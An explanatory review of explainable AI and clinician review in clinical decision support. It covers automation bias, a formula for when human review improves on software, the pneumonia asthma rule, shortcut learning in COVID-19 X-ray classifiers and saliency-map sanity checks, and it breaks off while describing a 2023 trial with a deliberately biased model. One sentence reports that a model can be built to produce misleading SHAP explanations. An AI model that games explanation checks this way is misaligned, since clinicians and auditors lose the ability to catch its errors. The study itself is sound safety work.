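# Explainable AI and human oversight in clinical decision support: what each delivers and where each fails

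## What explanations and clinician review are meant to do

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice on diagnosis, prevention or treatment. Older systems apply rules that a programmer wrote, such as warning a doctor who prescribes two drugs that interact. Newer systems learn from past data or recognise patterns. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies, defines AI-based decision support in this way. These newer systems produce some wrong outputs, and they are harder to understand because a model may combine hundreds of measurements or millions of pixels in a calculation that no clinician could follow.

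Hospitals, regulators and developers rely on two safeguards against wrong AI outputs. One is an explanation, which is anything shown with an output to account for why the system produced it. The other is clinician review, often called "human in the loop", in which a clinician must consider the output before it affects care. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) uses "loop" more broadly, counting design, governance and learning loops as well as the clinical one.

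Clinicians now mostly encounter three kinds of decision support. In an emergency department, a risk-scoring tool calculates the probability of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) from the vital signs and blood results in a patient's record, and alerts a nurse when it passes a threshold. In radiology, image-reading software marks a suspicious area on a chest X-ray or mammogram before the radiologist writes the report. In a general practice, a doctor describes a patient to an assistant built on a large language model such as GPT-4 (an AI system, trained on text, that answers questions and writes prose), and the assistant returns possible diagnoses or a draft plan.

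Regulation of these products is uneven. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) points out that regulators treat radiology software as a medical device, while hospitals often build their own risk scores without regulation, and the language models used in primary care are often general-purpose products that no medical regulator has examined. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, calls the clinician the "final filter" for all such outputs, though for some of them the clinician may be the only filter.

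### The argument for explanations

Explanations are meant to improve safety by letting clinicians see when the system is wrong. Suppose the sepsis score jumps for a patient who looks well, and the screen shows that most of the jump came from a heart rate reading of 190. The nurse sees that an electrode has come loose and ignores the alert. If the screen had instead shown that the jump came from falling blood pressure and rising lactate (a blood marker of tissues short of oxygen), the nurse would have called a doctor.

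The claim depends on three conditions. First, the explanation must be faithful, meaning it reports what actually determined the output. If the heart rate had little effect on the output, the nurse dismissed the alert for an irrelevant reason. Second, the clinician must understand the explanation in the seconds available and without training in statistics. Third, when the output is wrong, the explanation must look wrong too. This condition gets less attention than faithfulness, but it is just as necessary. If a patient is unusual, a model can be wrong while relying on exactly the signs a good doctor would use, and a perfectly faithful explanation will then make the error more convincing.

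Explanations come in five common kinds, and they differ most in how they stand to faithfulness.

An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can read its whole calculation. One example is a score that gives one point for age over 65, two for low blood pressure and one for confusion. The model is its own explanation, so the explanation is necessarily faithful.

The other kinds are usually post hoc explanations, which a second method produces after an opaque model has given its output. Feature scores give each input a share of the result. In SHAP, a widely used method, the shares add up to the difference between a patient's prediction and the average one. If the average predicted risk is 8 per cent and the patient's is 32, the 24 points between them might divide into 12 for lactate, 7 for breathing rate and 5 for age. A heat map, also called a saliency map, colours the parts of an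 image that supposedly influenced the output. One way to make it is to cover the image patch by patch and record how far the output falls each time. The map shows which areas influenced the output, but not what the model detected there, which might be a tumour or the edge of a dressing.

Similar cases are past patients whose data the model treats as close to the current patient's, shown with their known diagnoses so that the clinician can judge how alike they are. Written reasoning, also called chain-of-thought, is the step-by-step justification that a language model writes with its answer. It is the easiest kind of explanation to read because it reads like a colleague's note. But the model generates this text the same way it generates any other, and the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer.

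All five can be local, meaning that they concern a particular patient. Global explanations describe how a model is built and how well it performs overall. The few direct comparisons that Jackson and colleagues found favoured local explanations.

Explanations should aim for what Jackson and colleagues call "appropriate trust", meaning that clinicians accept advice when it deserves acceptance and reject it when it does not. Developers have often aimed to increase trust in the software instead, but an explanation that makes doctors accept everything more readily also makes them accept more wrong outputs. Results so far are mixed. In the thirteen studies that tested whether explanations improved performance, they helped in five, made no difference in six and did harm in two.

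### The argument for clinician review

A wrong output harms a patient only if someone acts on it. Clinician review is meant to prevent this by having a trained person catch wrong outputs first. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* says that AI needs human oversight "to identify errors and build trust."

There is good reason to expect clinician review to work, because the clinician has information that the software lacks. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review, describes a system for reading prostate scans in which the radiologist can confirm, modify or reject each assessment, using facts about the patient that the algorithm never received. For example, a scan does not show that the patient had a biopsy last week. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), a law article, notes that central bodies can test a product in general, while clinician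 review assumes that the clinician in the room knows this patient and this hospital.

In a commentary, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen write that clinician review protects patients only if clinicians know the system, have time to assess its outputs, have the authority to challenge them and can intervene in practice. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that clinicians must be able to inspect the underlying clinical information and to keep working safely when the system is down. They also need diagnostic skill, because a doctor who could not have made the diagnosis unaided is poorly placed to notice that the software has got it wrong.

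Clinicians can face pressure to follow an AI tool even when they are formally free to reject its advice, so authority is harder to secure than it looks. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule with ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the doctor follows the tool, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor overrides it (departs from the AI's advice), the doctor must write a justification and reassure the patient. If the tool then turns out to be right, the patient's cancer is diagnosed late and the doctor faces a possible lawsuit.

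For reasons like this, some writers doubt that review does much. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, a Viewpoint in the *Lancet*, call it more symbolic reassurance than substantive protection. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* makes the narrower and more useful point that a nominal checkpoint can satisfy a procedure while leaving the algorithm's influence much the same. It recommends that institutions specify who reviews, when, with what information and with what power to reverse the decision. Regulators have meanwhile committed themselves to review. In the European Union, human oversight of high-risk systems is a legal duty, as *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, explains.

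Clinician review can be arranged in several ways, which protect against different things. In one, the clinician records a judgement before seeing the output, then decides whether to change it. This keeps the two opinions independent, but it takes longer, and a clinician who has committed to an answer may be slow to give it up. In another, the output is on the screen from the start. This is quicker, but the clinician never finds out what they would have concluded without it. Among the studies that Jackson and colleagues collected, only one compared these arrangements, and it found better performance when the advice came first.

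Arrangements also differ in which cases the clinician sees. A radiologist may read every image, whether or not the software has marked it. A nurse who gets sepsis alerts may look closely only at flagged patients. This review can catch false alarms but not misses, because a patient with sepsis and a low score generates no alert. *Beyond Benchmarks* foresees a more selective scheme for later, more general medical AI. Software would predict how likely each output is to fail, staff would accept the predicted successes and discard the predicted failures, and clinicians would review only the borderline cases. This would save a great deal of labour, but safety would depend entirely on the prediction, since staff would accept any wrong output that the software confidently predicted to be right.

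### Automation bias

The main psychological objection to clinician review comes from aviation research. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how pilots, and students in simulated cockpits, work with automated aids that are usually right. They used the term automation bias for the tendency to favour automated advice over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. This bias can lead people to follow wrong advice (commission errors) or miss problems that the system did not flag (omission errors).

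Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment that shows both. Eighty students performed a simplified flying task on a computer, tracking a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The experimenters told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always correct. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave an instruction that contradicted the instruments on six others.

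Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, while students with it missed 2.44. The unaided group therefore caught about 97 per cent of the events and the aided group about 59 per cent. (The report's discussion gives 65 per cent for the aided group, which does not match its own average.) Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though a reliable gauge was in view. The participants were undergraduates earning course credit, so these figures should not be used to estimate a rate for doctors. But both groups faced the same six unannounced events, and the unaided students detected nearly all of them, so the comparison is good evidence that having the aid made students less watchful.

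In a second experiment in the same report, neither adding a second crew member nor telling people to verify every directive reduced either kind of error. Teaching people about automation bias reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots, holding them externally accountable had no significant effect, though pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

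The concept of automation bias entered medicine largely through *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012), a systematic review that screened 13,821 papers from several fields and kept 74. It found that trust in the system, low self-confidence, inexperience, workload and time pressure all affect automation bias. Kate Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), presents the review at greater length. It also pools four healthcare experiments and estimates that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent compared with no advice.

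Goddard also points out that when a doctor receives wrong advice and gives a wrong answer, the advice may have caused the mistake, or the doctor might have made it anyway. The clearest evidence that the advice caused it is when the doctor records a right answer, sees the advice and changes to a wrong one. Experiments that don't ask for a first answer need a comparison group without advice to distinguish these possibilities.

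Automation bias is a tendency in judgement, while over-reliance and under-reliance are behaviours. Over-reliance is following incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring correct advice. Automation researchers also call these misuse and disuse, and Goddard observes that they have studied disuse far more. The same hospital staff can do both, for example by deferring to a polished image reader and dismissing an alarm that sounds forty times a shift. Measures against one also affect the other. A warning that makes clinicians more suspicious of everything will reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

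Language models may make over-reliance worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review, raises the concern that their fluent, confident prose conveys more certainty than their answers warrant, but it identified no studies that had tested this directly.

### When review beats the software alone

Whether a reviewing clinician improves on the software depends on three numbers. Let *a* be the probability that the AI is right. Let *c* be the probability that the clinician ends up right when the AI is right, and *w* the probability that the clinician ends up right when the AI is wrong. The pair can reach a right answer by either route, so

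joint accuracy = *ac* + (1 − *a*)*w*.

Without review, accuracy is simply *a*. Review therefore does better only if

(1 − *a*)*w* > *a*(1 − *c*).

The left side represents the AI's errors that the clinician corrects, and the right side represents the AI's correct answers that the clinician wrongly overrides. Under-reliance makes the right side larger, and over-reliance makes the left side smaller.

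If an AI is right about 900 of 1,000 patients (*a* = 0.90) and the clinician reviewing it has *c* = 0.95 and *w* = 0.30, the clinician keeps 855 of the right answers, overturns 45, and corrects 30 of the 100 wrong ones. Joint accuracy is 0.885, which is worse than the AI's 0.90 alone. If a weaker AI has *a* = 0.80 and a more alert clinician has the same *c* but *w* = 0.50, the clinician overturns 40 right answers but corrects 100 wrong ones, and joint accuracy is 0.86, compared with 0.80 for the AI alone.

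| | AI right (*a*) | Right when AI is right (*c*) | Right when AI is wrong (*w*) | Rescued per 1,000 | Spoiled per 1,000 | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger AI | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 30 | 45 | 0.885 |
| Weaker AI | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 100 | 40 | 0.86 |

Both the software and the reviewer differ between these rows, but the difference in software alone would change the share of errors a reviewer must catch to improve accuracy. With *c* at 0.95, that share is more than 20 per cent for the weaker AI and more than 45 per cent for the stronger one. At *a* = 0.98, no reviewer with that *c* can break even. Even one who caught every error would lower accuracy to about 0.95, because wrongly overturning 5 per cent of the right answers adds more errors than correcting all the wrong ones removes.

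AHRQ describes automation complacency, the habit of monitoring a system poorly, as strongest when the system is highly reliable, so *w* may well fall as *a* rises. But *w* can also be low for a reason unrelated to bias, since the cases the software gets wrong may also be hard for doctors. Measuring how much the advice itself lowers *w* requires knowing how clinicians do on those same cases without it.

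Skitka's students fit the formula. Their aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. The students responded correctly to 94 per cent of those events and to 47 per cent of the other 12. Their joint accuracy with the aid was 88.7 per cent, slightly above the 88 per cent of the aid alone and clearly above the 83.7 per cent of students with no aid. A hospital deciding whether to buy a tool should compare doctors with and without it, while a hospital deciding whether to drop the review should compare doctors using the tool with the tool alone. The two comparisons can have opposite results. When Goddard gave 26 general practitioners prescribing advice that was right 70 per cent of the time, their accuracy rose from 50.4 to 58.3 per cent, which was still below the accuracy of the advice.

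The formula also provides a stricter test for explanations: a good one raises *w* without lowering *c*. An explanation that only makes the software more persuasive raises *c* and lowers *w*, which can look like progress because joint accuracy may still rise. If *c* goes from 0.95 to 0.98 in the first example while *w* drops from 0.30 to 0.10, joint accuracy rises from 0.885 to 0.892, but the clinician catches 10 errors per 1,000 patients instead of 30. If the clinician approves everything, *c* is 1, *w* is 0, and joint accuracy equals *a*, the same as with no review.

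Accuracy doesn't measure harm, because some errors are worse than others. In the earlier example, the reviewer corrected 30 of the software's wrong answers but changed 45 right ones to wrong, so accuracy fell. Suppose the 30 were cancers the software had missed, and the 45 were healthy people whom the reviewer sent for an extra scan. If a missed cancer counts as ten units of harm and a needless scan as one, the review prevented 300 units and caused 45. If the two kinds of error were reversed, accuracy would be the same, but the review would prevent 30 units and cause 450.

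## What explanations reveal to developers: a pneumonia risk model and chest X-ray classifiers

Before clinicians see a model's output, developers can use explanations to look for faults in it across thousands of past cases. In two well-documented examples, a pneumonia risk model and a group of chest X-ray classifiers, the models scored well on the usual test but relied on patterns that would have led to errors in the care of patients elsewhere.

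### Asthma in a pneumonia risk model

In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, the most accurate models were neural networks, which pass a patient's data through layers of weighted sums that nobody can read directly. On one dataset, the neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients.

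The reason for the choice came from a third method, which was less accurate than the neural networks but produced readable if-then rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, although doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia. In a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls taking the rule to the doctors at the next project meeting. They thought the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

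The rule was therefore accurate for past patients but dangerous as a guide to admission. A hospital that followed it would have sent patients with asthma home without the treatment that had kept earlier patients alive. Testing the model on more patients from the same records would not have exposed the problem, because those records contain the same pattern and a model that uses it scores better. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unrepaired model works well for a health insurer, which only needs to predict deaths under existing care.

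The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, though they could not inspect the networks to check. They knew several ways to repair it, such as deleting asthma from the data, but decided against using the networks because similar patterns might remain undetected. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk and recommended sending them home.

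In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a method that was meant to be both accurate and readable. It covered 14,199 patients, of whom about 11 per cent had died. A generalised additive model has the form

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + ...

E[y] is the predicted probability of death, and each x is one fact about the patient, such as age or temperature. Each f is a curve, learned from the data, that converts its fact into risk points, and b is a baseline. The function g converts a probability *p* into log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so the model can add up the contributions and still give a probability between 0 and 100 per cent. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

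For instance, a baseline risk of 10 per cent is about −2.2 in log odds. In the pneumonia model, being 86 years old adds 0.35 and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. The total is then −0.85, or a risk of 30 per cent.

The full model had 46 such curves and ten terms for pairs of facts, such as age together with cancer. A doctor could look at each of these 56 graphs. The one for asthma showed a lower risk for patients with asthma. An expert can repair the model by setting that term to zero or redrawing the graph so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero across the training patients, so removing one does not bias the predictions.

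The graphs also revealed problems that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk, perhaps for the same reason as asthma. The graph for heart rate had no patients between 40 and 120 beats a minute, apparently because the people who compiled the data had entered every normal rate as zero.

The model was readable without being less accurate. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for random forests and 0.849 for boosted trees, both opaque methods, and 0.843 for logistic regression. But someone with medical knowledge had to notice that the asthma graph was strange, and a false pattern that matched medical expectations would have attracted no attention. Caruana and colleagues also warn that the curves show correlations, and that a curve can change shape when developers add or remove other inputs and retrain the model. Their paper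 is evidence that readable models expose faults, but it reports no trial of the repaired model, so it doesn't show whether patients do better.

### How Shapley values divide a prediction

An opaque model has no curves to read, but a developer can estimate the effect of each input without seeing inside the model. SHAP, a feature-scoring method, does this with Shapley values, which economists devised to divide a joint payoff fairly among the players who earned it.

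The earlier patient has a predicted risk of 32 per cent, which is 24 points above the average of 8. Suppose that giving the model only the patient's lactate raises the prediction by 9 points, and giving it only the breathing rate raises it by 4. Giving it both raises the prediction by 19 points, more than the two separate effects combined. Lactate therefore adds 9 points if it is included before breathing rate and 15 if it is included afterwards, while age adds 5 points in any order. The Shapley value is the average contribution over all possible orders, which is 12 for lactate. The same calculation gives 7 for breathing rate and 5 for age, and the three values add up to 24.

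In general, for *n* inputs, the share of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the model's average prediction when it knows only the inputs in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*.

With the 46 facts in the pneumonia data, there are about 35 trillion such sets for each input, so SHAP has to approximate. *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging* notes that it estimates the shares by running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. To hide an input, SHAP usually replaces its value with values from other patients, which can create impossible patients, such as a 20-year-old with the medical history of a 90-year-old. The model's predictions for such patients mean little, but they are still included in the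 average. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) reports that someone can also exploit this weakness to build a model that is designed to produce misleading SHAP explanations, and relays a recommendation to exclude unrealistic patients from the calculation.

For an additive model without paired terms, the Shapley values on the log-odds scale are the patient's points on each curve. SHAP did not exist in the 1990s, but if the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern, it would probably have given asthma a negative value for patient after patient with the condition. Someone would still have had to look at those patients together to notice the pattern.

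### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-ray classifiers

In 2020 several research groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected a problem with how these groups had assembled their data. The positive images came from one source and the negative images from another, so any difference between the sources would perfectly separate positive from negative images. An Allen School (2021) article from the researchers' university calls this worst-case confounding. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease.

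DeGrave and colleagues reproduced the standard approach by training a network on 408 positive X-rays from a public collection, gathered largely from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. The network did well on new images from the same two sources, but its performance fell by half on X-rays from Spain. Performance also dropped sharply when they trained a network on the Spanish images and tested it on the first set, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from one region.

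The researchers then checked other explanations for the drop. Simpler models did no better. Counting an X-ray as positive only when a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it didn't help either, which ruled out the explanation that the two datasets just differed in how severe the disease was. The tests at other hospitals had shown that the networks relied on something that didn't work there, so the team used heat maps to find out what it was.

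### How a heat map is computed

The simplest heat map uses gradients. A developer feeds an X-ray to the network and records the score for a diagnosis, S. The software works backwards through the network's layers to calculate ∂S/∂xᵢ for every pixel *i*, the rate at which S changes as that pixel gets brighter. It colours each pixel according to the size of that number.

Gradients can miss important pixels. Suppose the score rises in step with a pixel's brightness until the brightness reaches 1, and then stays flat. At a brightness of 2 the gradient is zero, although blacking out the pixel would lower the score by 1. Integrated Gradients solves this by starting from a neutral image, such as a black one, and turning it gradually into the real image while averaging the gradient along the way:

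IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x̄ is the neutral (black) image and α runs from 0 (neutral) to 1 (real). In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change in brightness, 2, gives the pixel its full credit of 1. DeGrave and colleagues used Expected Gradients, a version that replaces the neutral image with many real ones (here, X-rays without COVID-19) and averages the results.

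Grad-CAM, which is common in medical imaging, works on a coarse grid near the end of the network, where each cell summarises a patch of the image. For each cell, it adds up the patterns the network has detected, weighting each by how strongly the score responds to it. The software then stretches the grid to the size of the X-ray and overlays it, as *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* describes.

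### What the heat maps found

In the COVID-19 networks, the heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, arrows drawn on it, and the letters that radiographers place on a film to mark left or right. The style of these letters differed between the source of the COVID-positive images and the source of the negative ones.

A second method gave similar results. The team trained a generative network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and looked at what the network changed. It made the lungs cloudier, as the real disease does, but it also added or removed letters and altered the borders of the image.

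DeGrave and colleagues then tested these clues by swapping the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray and running the network again. The network's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, almost none had as large an effect. These figures come from one pair of images, so they don't show how strong the effect usually is.

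Tests at other hospitals therefore detected the failure, heat maps suggested a cause, and the swaps confirmed it. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* gives the same order of events and reports that the team audited hundreds of models. An external test can also miss shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken at new hospitals as well as the original ones. If COVID-19 is more common in men at both hospitals, a network that uses sex as a shortcut will keep some of its apparent accuracy at the second.

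Heat maps also fail to reveal shortcuts that are spread across the whole image, such as differences in sharpness or contrast, because they only mark locations. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a later audit that used classifiers built to respond to a single shortcut. If such a classifier can tell positive from negative X-rays, the dataset contains that shortcut. The audit found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open dataset, and none in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

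There is no evidence that these networks harmed patients. Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI models rely on shortcuts* reports that multiple hospitals had installed one of them, COVID-Net, possibly only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was "rare or nonexistent".

### Testing whether heat maps are faithful

The swaps were necessary because a heat map can look sensible without being faithful to the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests based on the requirement that if a map reflects what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map.

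In the first test, the researchers replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the new heat maps with the original. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a shirt might be labelled "shoe", and trained a new network to memorise the shuffled labels. The tests used photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, not medical images.

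Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, failed both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any learning. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. Randomising the weights scrambled which pixels counted for and against the answer, but the outline of a bird remained visible, so a person judging by eye could have taken the map for a valid one. Expected Gradients belongs to the same family as Integrated Gradients, which is a good reason to rely more on DeGrave's swaps than on the maps.

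*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test results depend on the task. Its experiments used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation also passed on these images, so its original failure may be partly due to using pictures with only one object to outline. Developers still use the tests. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to a newer network designed so that people can trace its output to patches of the image. The maps changed greatly, as they should. Passing is a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on what the network has learned and still misrepresent it.

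Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, examined whether heat maps mark the place where a radiologist sees the disease. They tested seven heat-map methods on ten findings in chest X-rays, such as fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists outlined each finding to set the standard, and three others outlined it to show how closely human experts agree. The team measured overlap (the area two outlines share, divided by the area they cover together) and hits (whether the hottest point of the map fell inside the standard outline).

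Grad-CAM did best of the seven but worse than the radiologists. Its average overlap was 26.6 per cent lower than theirs in the preprint and 24.0 per cent lower in the journal version, and its hit rate was 29.4 per cent lower in the preprint. Its overlap was 76 per cent lower than the radiologists' for lung lesions but 56 per cent higher for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid). Small findings and complicated shapes were the hardest to locate. The Decoder's *Clinical AI widespread method performs poorly in benchmark* suggests that this may be because the grid behind the map is often only 14 cells by 14. When the grid is stretched over an image about 2,000 pixels wide, each cell covers a square about 140 pixels across.

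The network detected support devices such as tubes and pacemakers very accurately (AUC 0.969), but the hottest point of the heat map fell on the device only 36 per cent of the time. Saporta and colleagues could not tell whether the map failed to show what the network used or the network used some other part of the image. Any comparison of heat maps with radiologists' outlines has this limit. A map that highlighted the letter on a COVID-19 film would score zero, even though the swaps showed that the network did use the letter.

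Some studies report better agreement. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, Grad-CAM maps had an average overlap of 0.72 with radiologists' outlines, and 91 per cent of the hottest points were hits. The study covered 912 CT images and only one type of disease, which is easier than locating ten findings on flat X-rays. *PulmoX-Net* describes a chest X-ray classifier whose heat maps clinicians rated 4.39 out of 5 for plausibility. The clinicians reviewed 100 maps, all from correctly classified images, and found that 9 per cent highlighted artefacts. In both studies the developers assessed their own model with Grad-CAM, and neither study repeats Saporta's comparison with a newer method, so they are weak evidence that the problem has been solved.

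### Whether validation should carry the weight

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that explanations of this kind cannot justify trusting a single decision, and that trust should rest on thorough validation instead. Cinà and colleagues summarise the first point as saying that explanations can help people understand a system in general, but that a user looking at one case often cannot tell whether the explanation makes sense and relies on intuition.

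In a 2020 talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi cited an experiment in which people caught fewer obvious errors from a model that showed its formula than from one that didn't. Even a faithful explanation could therefore increase over-reliance. She still wanted explanations for audits, where specialists search a system for bias and other faults.

Critics of explainable AI often argue that software should be judged like drugs, with validation coming before understanding. Doctors prescribe some medicines without knowing how they work because trials have shown that they are effective. Cinà and colleagues answer that validation and explanation can be used together. They argue that developers should use explanations to discard implausible models before a trial begins, because trials are slow and expensive and their participants often differ from ordinary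 patients.

The pneumonia model supports this answer better than any example Cinà and colleagues give. Testing it at a second hospital would probably not have revealed the fault, because doctors there would also have sent patients with asthma to intensive care. A randomised trial could have revealed it, but only by sending some of those patients home on the model's advice. The X-ray classifiers support Ghassemi's side. A test on images from another country showed that something was wrong before anyone had drawn a heat map, and a doctor could not have judged whether to believe the diagnosis from one map that highlighted both the lungs and a letter on the image.

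### The case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects post hoc explanation for a different reason and argues that developers should build models people can read instead. She says an explanation that matched an opaque model completely would make the original unnecessary, and any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. It can also predict the same outputs on a different basis. Her example is software that predicts rearrest from a person's age and criminal record. Because both are correlated with race in the data, an explanation based on race could match the software's predictions fairly well while misdescribing how it works.

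This argument applies most directly to explanations that are separate models. Integrated Gradients uses the original network's gradients, so it does not imitate the network in this sense. Heat maps mark a place without showing what the network detected there. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a dog produces almost the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". Developers usually publish only the map for the correct answer, which hides the problem.

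Her second claim is that readable models need not be less accurate. She reports little difference between simple and complex methods for data in which each input has a meaning, such as age or blood pressure. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1 per cent. Reading the models let the team correct the data and improve the predictions by much more. The pneumonia results are consistent with this. She accepts that opaque networks brought large gains for images and that a readable model is harder to define there. She still believes developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

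Babic and colleagues, quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, dispute this. They agree that post hoc explanations give a false impression of understanding, but they hold that the opaque model is typically the most accurate. Cinà and colleagues take a middle position. They recommend a simple model wherever possible and would decide case by case when a simple model would be less accurate.

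Additive models also become harder to read as they grow. Caruana and colleagues built a second one to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It matched the best opaque method (AUC 0.783 against 0.784), but it had more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to inspect as graphs. The researchers therefore sorted the terms by importance and showed the top six for each patient. Every term was still faithful to the model, but a strange one far down the list could go unnoticed, as the asthma rule might have in a neural network. If the experiment Ghassemi cited holds for clinicians, even a short, fully readable formula may not help them catch errors.

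### Many cases or one patient

Distinguishing between the two users of an explanation eases much of this disagreement. A developer or auditor can compare thousands of explanations. Suppose one heat map in five is misleading. If 60 out of 100 maps highlight the letter on the film, an auditor still has a good reason to investigate, and can then swap the letters and measure the result. If the suspicion is wrong, the auditor has wasted some work.

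A clinician has one map for each patient, cannot tell whether it is misleading, and cannot rerun the network on an altered film. All 100 of the reviewed *PulmoX-Net* outputs were correct, so a clinician who took attention to artefacts as a sign of error would have rejected about nine correct answers. For the developers, the maps for those answers were a useful warning that the network might fail at a hospital with different equipment.

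Some clinics already use heat maps as a quality check on image-reading software, according to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time*. Pranav Rajpurkar, the senior researcher on Saporta's study, told The Decoder that the maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

Cinà and colleagues think this verdict fits images better than health records. A pixel means nothing by itself, but a doctor who sees that a prediction rests on a patient's glucose and body mass index can judge whether that is reasonable, and may know that the glucose reading was taken just after a meal. They add that clinicians who notice odd reasons for a prediction can report them. A report would be useful even if the doctor was mistaken about that patient, because the developers could check it against thousands of other patients.

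## Heat maps shown to clinicians: the 2023 trial with a biased X-ray model

A clinician can reject or report a badly founded prediction only after noticing that its explanation looks wrong. In December 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a trial in *JAMA* that tested whether hospital clinicians notice. They showed the clinicians a model they had deliberately trained to use the wrong parts of a chest X-ray. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration had already asked developers to let clinicians review a model's logic. But nobody had established that such a review catches errors.

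### What the clinicians saw

The trial was a vignette study, in which clinicians judge written cases instead of treating patients. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part online. Each case described a patient with acute respiratory failure and included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each case, the clinician judged separately whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways).

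According to The Hospitalist, a newspaper for hospital doctors, the first two of the nine cases came without AI, to measure baseline accuracy. The next six came with a model's rating for each disease, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. The last came with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heat map with every rating and 231 to see the ratings alone.

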